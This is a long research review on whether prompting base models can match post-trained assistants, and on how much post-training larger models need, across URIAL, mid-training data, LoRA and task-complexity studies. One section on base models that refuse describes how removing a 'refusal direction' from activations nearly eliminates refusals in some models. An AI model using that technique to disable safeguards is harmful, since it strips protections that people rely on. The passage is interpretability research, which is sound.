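For Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, the most its prompt could hold. Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning was clearly better on second answers for both models, even though neither method's examples contained follow-up questions. A prompted model seems to copy the single-turn pattern in its examples, while a fine-tuned one seems to learn something that carries over to the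 rest of a conversation.

A tuned assistant's advantage on single questions therefore comes from being able to use thousands of examples, and presumably also from methods such as RLHF. When examples are scarce, changing the weights does not by itself provide this advantage. The experiment covers only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it does not show whether a larger model would need more fine-tuning data to outperform a good prompt.

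Both prompting and fine-tuning did worse with examples from Evol-Instruct, an older collection, than with the higher-quality examples from SkillMix. For fine-tuning, the drop was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B than for Mistral, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that better pretraining can partly make up for poor fine-tuning data.

### Models below ten billion parameters

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, also tested URIAL, using Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of EuroLLM, a family built for European languages. They used just-eval-instruct, the test from the original URIAL study, with a GPT-4 model as the judge. The scores are averages over the five aspects other than safety, on a scale of 1 to 5.

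| Base model | Zero-shot | URIAL | Tuned | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 1.50 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 | 34% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 0.32 | 80% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 | 96% |

The gap shrinks with size in both Llama and EuroLLM, but for different reasons. In Llama, it halves because the larger base model is much better on its own, so training adds 1.17 points, compared with 2.21 for the smaller model. The prompt recovers about a third of the gain from training at either size. In EuroLLM, the prompt recovers a larger share of the gain in the bigger model.

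The gap differs more between the families than between the sizes. At 8 to 9 billion parameters, EuroLLM's gap is 0.75 points smaller than Llama's. EuroLLM's higher prompted score accounts for 0.42 of this, and its lower tuned score for the other 0.33. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that Llama's post-training included preference training and EuroLLM's did not. The tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama scores almost as well as the tuned 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, 4.20 against 4.29.

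Average scores also hide unusable answers. Answers that ran on until they hit the length limit or contained unrequested code made up 23.75% of Llama 3.2 1B's zero-shot answers and 13.40% of its answers with URIAL. The tuned model made fewer such errors. A small model can therefore remain unreliable even when a prompt makes its typical answer acceptable.

The larger Llama model made better use of a longer prompt. Its gap fell to 0.48 with twelve examples instead of three. The 1-billion-parameter model did best with six, which reduced its gap only to 1.34, and it got worse with twelve. With the best number of examples for each model, the share of the gap closed does rise with size, from 39% to 59%. The researchers chose those numbers of examples using the same test they used for scoring, which makes the prompt look slightly better than it is at both sizes. Still, results with the standard three-example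 prompt may understate how much more a larger model can learn from its context.

The gap can vary by language even at a single model size. For EuroLLM 9B, it was 0.02 in English, 0.32 in French and 0.36 in Spanish. English makes up half of that model's training data, and French and Spanish about 6% each. Ponce and Etchegoyhen think this difference probably explains why prompting works better in English. If so, a gap that narrows with size in one language is weak evidence about the gap in a language with less training data.

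### Newer and larger models

GPT-4 is the only closed commercial model in these comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues could include it because OpenAI gave them access to the base version through a research programme. The four 2026 studies below cover newer open models, but none used an assistant prompt. They compare tuned models with bare base models, or with base models given worked examples or steered in some other way.

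On KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, *Everything in Moderation* (2026) measured Alibaba's Qwen3 models without examples:

| Qwen3 model | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.88 | 63.08 | 21.20 |
| 8B | 43.00 | 63.80 | 20.80 |
| 30B-A3B | 56.48 | 66.88 | 10.40 |

This difference is the whole gain from training, so it is an upper limit on the gap as long as prompting doesn't lower the score. The limit hardly changes between 4 and 8 billion parameters and then halves. However, the last model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the ordinary 14-billion-parameter base model scored higher, at 60.56, so the last model's place in an ordering by size is unclear. Training still adds ten points to it, so the gap could be substantial.

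*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving both versions eight worked examples. The tuned Llama 3 model led by 7.35 points at 3 billion parameters but trailed by 3.86 at 70 billion. The tuned Qwen3 model led by 2.57 points at 0.6 billion, 3.11 at 8 billion and 1.21 at 14 billion. For the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, the base model led by 2.05 points.

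These results probably overstate the base models' leads. Scoring the best of twenty attempts already favours erratic models, and the base models also began each attempt with a different first token, which produces varied solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of their twenty attempts must have been nearly identical. The size of the lead also depends on the grading program. On another mathematics test, the Qwen3-14B base model was 10.8 points ahead of the tuned one under one grader and 0.8 ahead under another. The paper's results on medical calculations look unreliable, because two different 3-billion-parameter base models have exactly the same score in six of the seven categories.

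The benefit of training can also grow with size. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied how often models give up a correct answer under pressure. Larger tuned models did so less often than smaller ones, while the rate for base models stayed flat. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made models easier to sway. Yet in 81% of paired comparisons between base models, the larger one favoured the truth by a wider margin after the manipulation. Training appears to turn this wider margin into fewer abandoned answers, but the paper does not test whether an assistant prompt could do the same.

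*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) finds that, across model families and sizes, tuned models' scores correlate closely with the scores their base models get when prompted with examples. This suggests that both methods draw on the same underlying abilities, but the correlation doesn't show that the gap is small or shrinking. If every tuned model scored exactly two points above its prompted base model, the correlation would be perfect even though the gap stayed the same at every size.

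Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steered base models' output without changing their weights. They trained a second network, usually as large as the base model, to predict the quality of the finished answer, and used it to guide the choice of token wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. When they steered 20% to 40% of tokens, Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters matched or beat their tuned versions on most of the tests. Llama-3 base models with 1 and 3 billion parameters matched theirs on safety but scored lower on helpfulness and honesty.

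The second network has learned from the kind of data that developers use in post-training, so this doesn't test what a prompt can do, but it does show how much the base model matters. On 100 everyday requests, the Qwen3-1.7B base model scored 1.81 with an automatic judge without any steering. The Llama-3.2-1B base model scored −17.96, and reached only −8.52 with every token steered. The Qwen model is somewhat larger, but Hu and colleagues attribute Llama's remaining shortfall to the base model's weak fluency, and Qwen's pretraining may already have included text resembling an assistant's answers.

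## Do newer base models already contain assistant training data?

Many newer base models have already been trained on assistant data. Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Qwen were all trained on instructions, answers or other models' reasoning before post-training officially began, according to their developers. Such a base model has therefore already had some of the training that is supposed to distinguish a fine-tuned assistant from a prompted one.

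Suppose a developer moves a million example answers from the fine-tuning set to the end of pretraining. The tuned assistant has still seen all of them and may score the same as before, but the base model now answers better, so the gap between the two shrinks. The assistant depends on those examples as much as it did before, so the smaller gap doesn't show that training on them is superficial.

### Instruction data before post-training

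Assistant training data usually enters base models during *mid-training*. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture while the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) declines.

AI2 has published the full training data mixture for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, academic PDFs and code. Mid-training adds 100 billion more, including 6.1 billion tokens of instructions with answers and about 8.3 billion of thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The team included both to prepare the model for post-training, and it considers the result a base model.

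Together they make up 14% of mid-training but only about 0.25% of all the text the model was trained on. Even that small share is far more data than fine-tuning requires. Zhou and colleagues tuned LIMA on 1,000 examples, while Olmo 3's mid-training contains about 1.45 million documents from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, AI2's earlier post-training recipe. It also contains 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection that grew out of the datasets Wei and colleagues used for fine-tuning in 2021.

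The exact amount depends on what counts as assistant text. Another 14% of the mixture consists of questions and answers that language models wrote from Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and other web text. A model trained on these learns that an answer follows a question, even though they are not conversations.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on over 11 trillion tokens, with instruction and reasoning datasets included in roughly the last trillion. After a further stage for longer texts, the team did "reasoning mid-training", which made four passes over 35 billion tokens, for a total of about 140 billion. The data came from two collections of reasoning examples, one of which has "Post-Training" in its name, and the team put it in a chat format. The supervised fine-tuning that followed covered only about 8 billion tokens, including repeats.

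How large SmolLM3's post-training looks therefore depends heavily on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) one calls the base model. The reasoning stage's 140 billion tokens count as post-training if the base model is the checkpoint from before that stage, and as base model training if it is the one from after. The same choice matters for Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measurements of task complexity, which use SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

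*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2, like earlier Qwen models, partly on high-quality instruction data for many tasks, to improve in-context learning and instruction following. It doesn't give the amount of instruction data. Alibaba also used existing Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it.

Later generations extended the practice. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and its mathematical counterpart to write pretraining text, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of tokens written by Qwen2.5 models, in formats that include textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. This text is a substantial part of Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens, but the report does not give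 separate amounts for instructions and textbooks.

Tencent also made instruction data for pretraining *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). A model generated instructions from sources such as web pages and books, rewrote them to be harder, answered them, and filtered out poor answers. Small models can train on an even higher proportion of this kind of text. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a model with 370 million parameters that trained on about 350 billion tokens of educational web text, then about 250 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and instruction-following data. The synthetic data made up roughly 42% of the total.

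### Assistant text from the web

A base model's training data can also contain assistant text that nobody chose to include. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted its answers online, and web crawls collect them. This text is harder to count than the instruction datasets developers add themselves, because they would first have to recognize it among billions of pages.

Filtering can increase the share of assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize good text and used it to choose web pages for Olmo 3. Its positive examples included two collections of assistant dialogues, UltraChat and WildChat, and its negative examples were ordinary web pages. The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. This probably gives more weight to pages that read like an assistant's answers, whether a person or a model wrote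 them, though it doesn't add the dialogues themselves to the first stage of pretraining.

Meta's first LLaMA model can serve as a rough control because nearly all its training text predates ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers can hardly have influenced it. Comparing LLaMA with newer models can show which assistant behaviours need training text influenced by ChatGPT, although newer models differ in many other ways.

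### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for refusals, which many researchers had assumed models learn only in fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their tuned versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

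The models were Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. To the researchers' surprise, the small Qwen base model worked well with Qwen's chat template, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Gemma 2, eighteen times as large, mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense when given its own template, and the team had to modify the template. If the ability to act as an assistant depended only on size, Gemma 2 should have done better than Qwen.

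The researchers then recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to a base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, just as it does in tuned models. For these two families, fine-tuning seems to strengthen a refusal mechanism already present in the base model.

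LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its tuned version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop LLaMA 1's refusals. When the researchers added the direction they had found in the base model itself, the model often claimed that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed LLaMA 1 more deeply than the newer models.

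Assistant text in the newer models' pretraining data would explain this difference, but Kissane and colleagues don't claim that it does. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, and they tested only one model from before ChatGPT. After publishing, they learned from a comment that newer pretraining data may be filtered or partly synthetic, and added this to their limitations. Filtering could also explain the difference. Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and a model that has rarely seen anyone comply with a harmful request may refuse one even if it has never read a chatbot's refusal.

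One result in a comment below the post is evidence against the idea that base models need assistant text in their training data to refuse harmful requests. The comment tested Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on a text collection from 2020 that was not contaminated with assistant text. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user's and the assistant's turns, and all of them when the prompt began with a two-sentence description of a helpful and polite AI assistant. However, many of these refusals were incompetent, and the comment doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests.

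*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that a base model can build much of an assistant's character from what people have written about helpful people. It identifies a direction in the activations of two tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to acting as the assistant. When the matching base models completed self-descriptions, adding this direction shifted the completions towards helpful human characters. The association with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training. However, neither base model's training set is public, so either may have been trained on assistant dialogues.

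### Following instructions

Assistant text in pretraining data may matter more for following instructions than for tone. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) compares base models in reinforcement learning that uses no correct answers and rewards a model when its answers agree with one another. Qwen2.5 base models gave consistent answers from the start and followed instructions to put the final answer in a box. Llama 3 base models were so inconsistent that training failed. The researchers suspect that this difference comes from the question-and-answer text that tuned Qwen2 models generated for Qwen2.5's pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen math models were pretrained on similar text. If so, a template would only move those models away from the format they learned in pretraining.

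Both explanations are hypotheses about data that outsiders cannot inspect. An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues gives firmer evidence of how much the format matters. They put the Tülu 3 examples into short mid-training runs, with and without a chat template's special markers. With the markers, the model included them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer find the answer. When the team wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. AI2 removed the template and separated the turns with blank lines.

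The Qwen test can reveal one kind of exposure to assistant data, but a base model that fails with a chat template may still have trained on millions of assistant answers in another format. The choice of prompt format can therefore change a base model's measured gap by more than any plausible effect of size.

### Before and after mid-training

AI2's scores for Olmo 3 show how much the whole of mid-training changes a base model. Each row averages several benchmarks.

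| Test area | 7B before | 7B after | Gain | 32B before | 32B after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 21.3 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 9.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 3.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 3.3 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 5.1 |
| Written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 2.8 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 3.3 |

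In mathematics, the larger model's lead falls from 24.9 points to 9.9. If someone had used this test to measure the gap between the base models and their tuned versions, the choice of checkpoint could have affected both the size of the gap and how it changed with scale.

Most of these gains probably do not come from assistant text, because about 19 billion tokens of the mixture are synthetic mathematics. To isolate the effect of the instructions and thinking traces, Ettinger and colleagues trained on an earlier version of the mixture with and without them, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Including them improved every area, raising the base model's average from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

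That is direct evidence that using post-training data early improves a model that people will later call a base model. The improvement is modest, and it was measured on benchmarks rather than on requests to an assistant. The experiment included neither an assistant prompt nor a tuned version of each model, so it cannot show whether prompted(N) rises by more than tuned(N) and so narrows the gap.

The team fine-tuned some of its candidate mixtures. From the first of these to the last, the base models' average score rose 3.4 points, from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after fine-tuning rose 2.1 points, from 35.2 to 37.3. The two averages come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. They do show that developers now choose base training data partly by how well the model performs after tuning.

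### Size and generation

Assistant text in the pretraining data does not necessarily create a false size trend. If every model in a family is trained on the same data mixture, differences in exposure to assistant text cannot explain a gap that shrinks with model size. Larger models might make better use of a prompt, or they might learn more from the same assistant text.

Models of different sizes in the same family do not always train on the same mixture. The smallest Qwen2 model trained on 12 trillion tokens selected with a looser quality threshold, while the larger standard models trained on 7 trillion tokens of better text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduces a mid-training mixture for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and OLMo-Detect lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in its pool. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that three OLMo models, including the 32-billion one, share the same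 pretraining and mid-training data. But models can draw different amounts from a shared pool. By AI2's token counts, the 7-billion model had three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each, whose weights the team averaged, and the 32-billion model had three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion. Mid-training makes up 3.6% of the smaller model's total training tokens and 8.5% of the larger one's.

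The two sizes of Olmo 3 differ less. Both used mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens, but the larger model averages the results of two runs. The final stage, which teaches the models to handle long documents, takes two thirds of its text from the mid-training mixture and is twice as long for the larger model. In both families, the larger model was trained more on whatever assistant text the mixture contains.

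This problem is harder to avoid when comparing generations. Qwen2 models generated training text for Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 models generated training text for Qwen3, so the stronger base models were also trained on more assistant-written text. If the gap is smaller in a newer generation, either the stronger base model or the additional assistant text could be the cause. However, the gap widened from Llama-2 to Llama-3. Llama-3 was probably trained on more assistant text because its web crawl was later, but if so, that text was not enough to offset the improvement in the tuned models.

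### Separating the two causes

An experiment could separate the effect of model size from that of assistant text by training models of at least four sizes on identical data, with all known assistant text removed. Text from before November 2022 would be the safest source. Two copies of each model would then train further on the same number of tokens. Copy A would train on ordinary text, and copy B on the same text with a fixed share replaced by assistant dialogues. Without copy A, any benefit of extra training would look like a benefit of the dialogues.

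The researchers would score every branch bare, with one assistant prompt, and after one post-training recipe. They would also score each model before the split. Using G for the gap as before, the two effects are

size effect = G_A(large) − G_A(small),

data effect at size N = G_A(N) − G_B(N).

A negative size effect would mean that the gap shrinks with size even in models trained without assistant text. A positive data effect would mean that assistant text narrows the gap at a fixed size. If fine-tuned models scored the same in both branches, the dialogues would have replaced some of the fine-tuning that otherwise comes later. If the data effect grew with model size, the gap could shrink across a model family only because larger models learn more from the same dialogues.

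Some details could spoil the result. The dialogues should be in plain text, since chat markers alone can ruin a base model's score. The researchers would also have to remove test questions from the training data, because Ettinger and colleagues found entire benchmark test or validation sets in existing mid-training sources. The post-training recipe must also be the same at every size. Alibaba's recipe for Qwen3 varies by size, because it trains the smaller models to imitate larger ones instead of putting them through the full process.

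A cheaper version could start from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that AI2 released from before and after mid-training. Researchers could prompt both sizes with URIAL at both stages and fine-tune all four checkpoints the same way. This would measure the effect of all the mid-training data, including mathematics and code, not just the assistant data. The earlier checkpoints also would not be entirely free of assistant text, since their pretraining data includes documents collected as late as December 2024.

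## Do larger base models need less post-training?

Larger base models usually need less post-training to reach a given standard. They reach it with fewer examples, fewer trained parameters, or a shorter description of the change. Much of this advantage comes from starting closer to the standard, and in one set of experiments it seems to fade at the largest sizes.

If post-training becomes more superficial as base models grow, larger models should need less of it to reach a fixed result. Measuring that amount tests the claim more directly than measuring a score gap, because the gap also depends on the quality of the prompt, how well the developer tuned the comparison model, and the grader's preferences. The number of examples a model needs to reach 60% on a mathematics test depends on none of these, although it depends on the examples and the training method.

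However, the answer for the same models can depend on whether the standard is fixed or relative. A larger base model usually starts closer to any fixed score, so it would need less training to reach it even if it learned no faster. A relative standard, such as halving the model's own error rate or reaching 95% of its own best score, removes most of this head start.

### Training examples

The best-known evidence in 2023 that post-training needs little data was LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues tuned on 1,000 examples. In preference tests it tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which was tuned on 52 times as much data. It also beat OpenAI's DaVinci003, an RLHF model, by a smaller margin. Google's Bard gave a better answer than LIMA 42% of the time. Claude and GPT-4 were generally better than LIMA, although GPT-4 rated LIMA's answer above its own in 19% of cases. LIMA responded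 safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. These results all come from one size of base model, so they can't show whether a smaller model would have needed more examples.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx varied both the amount of data and the size of the model. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for a single task and tested them on new problems of the same kind. The scores roughly follow a power law,

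P = a D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The constant a is the score the formula predicts after one example, and a larger b means that further examples help more slowly. Solving for D gives the number of examples a model needs to reach a score:

D = (P / a)^b.

The next table applies this formula to the paper's constants. Each target is a score that the smallest model reaches with the available data, according to the fit for that model. An example of a two-step question is which government post was held by the actress who played a certain role.

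| Test and target score | Family | 7B or 8B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 60% | Llama-3 | 5,960 | – | 290 |
| Two-step questions, 33% | Llama-3 | 2,230 | – | 17 |
| Following instructions, 60% | Llama-3 | 2,810 | – | 230 |
| School mathematics, 20% | Llama-2 | 5,260 | 100 | under 1 |
| Following instructions, 40% | Llama-2 | 3,700 | 240 | 28 |

The larger model needs far fewer examples in every row. For Llama-3, the larger model needs about 12 to 130 times fewer than the smaller one. The smallest training set had 100 examples, so entries below 100 are extrapolations, and the 130 figure depends on one of these entries.

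The other numbers are also rough. The team could do only a few runs at 70 billion parameters and used batches four to eight times larger there, although they had found that batch size matters a lot with small datasets. For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, a second fit in the paper gives about 5,550 examples instead of 5,960. Errors of that size would not remove a twentyfold difference.

Most of the saving comes from the constant a, which reflects how well the model performs after very little training. The constant b shows no steady trend with model size. For Llama-2 in mathematics, it is 6.11, 7.28 and 6.91 from the smallest model to the largest. By these fits, going from 100 to 1,000 mathematics examples raises Llama-3-8B from 34% to 47% and Llama-3-70B from 53% to 69%. The larger model gains slightly more points and eliminates a third of its errors, compared with about a fifth for the smaller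 one. The larger model needs less data to match the smaller one, but it also improves more with additional data. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise conclude that larger and better base models benefit more from additional post-training data.

To see what the models learned from the training examples, the researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with more data.

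The use of preference tests helps to explain why LIMA seemed to need so little fine-tuning data. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of test problems correctly, and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. A preference test can therefore make 1,000 chat examples look sufficient for a task that the model mostly gets wrong.

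In another experiment, three versions of Llama-3-8B read a recent news item in the prompt and answered a question that took one further step of reasoning. The base model got 34% right, a version tuned on LIMA's examples 48%, and a version tuned on two-step questions 71%. Every version had the same fact in its prompt, so the scores differed because of how well each version could use it. Format probably explains some of the difference, because tuning on LIMA's examples also helped, but it closed only 14 of the 37 points between the base model and the best version.

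### Trained parameters

A model can learn a task from thousands of examples with very few trained parameters. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept every weight of the model fixed and trained only a short prefix for each task. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A written prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens, but Lester and colleagues trained new vectors and placed them before the input. A prefix of p vectors, each with e numbers, has p × e trained parameters, which comes to 20,480 for five vectors in their largest model.

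"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" compared full fine-tuning with training only a short prefix of input vectors while the model's weights stayed frozen. It tested five sizes of Google's T5 on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. Trained prefixes did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed with size and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, the prefix even matched a version fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, which had over 20,000 times as many parameters per task.

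Larger models could also use shorter prefixes. When Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 vectors, most model sizes needed more than one vector to perform well, but the 11-billion-parameter model did well with only one. They suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce the desired behaviour.

A larger model may need a smaller share of trained parameters, but not a smaller number. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, notes that one T5 model stopped improving when its trained prefix reached 20 vectors, and a larger one at 5. Each vector is longer in the larger model, so both prefixes contain about 20,000 parameters, which is 0.002% of the smaller model and 0.0002% of the larger one. The number is the better measure of how much a developer must add to a model, and it shows no saving between these two.

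Some of the size effect may arise because larger models tolerate unfavorable conditions better. T5 had learned to fill in blanks rather than continue text, so the team first trained it further on ordinary continuation, for a tenth as many steps as its original training. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer label, while the largest model still did well. The largest model was also the least sensitive to how the researchers chose the prefix's starting values.

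A trained prefix is also not equivalent to a written prompt. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in its prompt, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the fully fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 89.3. Each prefix was trained for one task, using that task's entire training set. The experiment therefore shows that a large model needs few trained parameters for a narrow task, which is easier than becoming a general assistant.

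Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by using reinforcement learning. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + AB.

Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about three million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team's version, TinyLoRA, adds

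W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and represent the main directions in which the matrix already acts. The matrices P are random and fixed, and training changes only v, a small set of numbers. Different parts of the network can share these numbers, so it is possible to train just one parameter for the whole model.

Training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. The size of this gain depends on the baseline. In the paper's comparison across six mathematics benchmarks, which uses Zeng and colleagues' scores for the untrained model, accuracy on GSM8K rises from 88.2% to 91.8%.

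That comparison includes two sizes of the model, and its averages allow a relative standard. The shares below are calculated from those averages.

| 3B: trained parameters | Average score | Share of full gain | 7B: trained parameters | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 0% | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 16 | 37.1 | 29% | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 63 | 39.9 | 47% | 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
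| 252 | 45.0 | 80% | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 504 | 46.1 | 88% | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| All | 48.0 | 100% | All | 55.2 | 100% |

The larger model achieves a greater share of its possible gain with fewer trained parameters. A higher starting score cannot explain this, because each model is measured against its own possible gain. Morris and colleagues also find, across the wider set of models they plot, that larger models need smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance.

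But training all the parameters adds about 15 points at both sizes, even though the change that produces the gain is simpler in the larger model. If we measure superficiality by the size of the change, post-training looks more superficial at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. If we measure it by how much the training adds, there is no difference.

Factors other than size also matter. Training 196 parameters in a math-specialized version of the 7-billion-parameter model produced only 29% of the full gain, far less than training 252 parameters did in the 3-billion-parameter model. Qwen models consistently needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

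The main results also concern models that were already instruction-tuned, so the 13 parameters improved an existing assistant rather than turning a base model into one. The results also depend on reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 76% to 83%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

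Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the reason is the amount of information the model has to learn. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, including many that are irrelevant to solving the problem, such as its exact wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the only outside information is whether each one is correct, which is at most one bit per answer. A tiny update may be able to store that much information but not the wording of thousands of solutions. If so, the number of parameters needed for the update depends as much on the form of the training signal as on the base model.

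### Bits of information

Examples and parameters are difficult to compare, since a 13-parameter update may be the product of thousands of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure *task complexity* in bits. For a task T, a score d and a model with weights θ, they define it as

C(T_d | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ d }.

P is a computer program, len(P) is its length in bits, and P_θ is the same program with free access to the model's weights. C(T_d | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score d using those weights. If a base model already does the task when prompted, a very short program is enough. If it lacks most of what the task requires, the program has to supply what is missing. By this measure, post-training becomes more superficial as models grow if C falls while d stays fixed.

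Researchers can only put an upper bound on the shortest length, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. They write programs and measure them, and the length of the shortest one that reaches a given score is the bound. Some of the team's programs contain a prompt, some contain examples and train the model on them, and some contain the weights of a small adapter such as LoRA. The programs store their text compressed with the model's own predictions, so a text that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

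The models were SmolLM3 and both sizes of Olmo 3. Most experiments used versions from before mid-training. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The table lists some of the programs that raised these scores.

| Base model | GSM8K score | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.6% | 5 million bits (about 625 kilobytes) |
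| Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (about 150 kilobytes) |

A program that reaches 72.2% also reaches any lower score, so the table allows comparisons at equal scores. To reach 67.6%, Olmo 3 32B needs at most 4,358 bits, less than a thousandth of the length of Olmo 3 7B's program. To reach 58.4%, Olmo 3 7B needs at most 5 million bits, a ten-thousandth of the length of SmolLM3's program.

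These ratios exaggerate the effect of size. Each comparison uses the smaller model's best score, and the last few points before a model's limit add the most to program length. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits are about enough to store a new 16-bit value for each of its 3 billion weights. A program that scored slightly below 58.4% might be far shorter. All the lengths are also upper bounds, so a better search could shorten the smaller models' programs and reduce the difference. SmolLM3 also comes from a different developer and was pretrained on different data. Only the two Olmo models belong to the same family, and two models are not enough to establish a trend.

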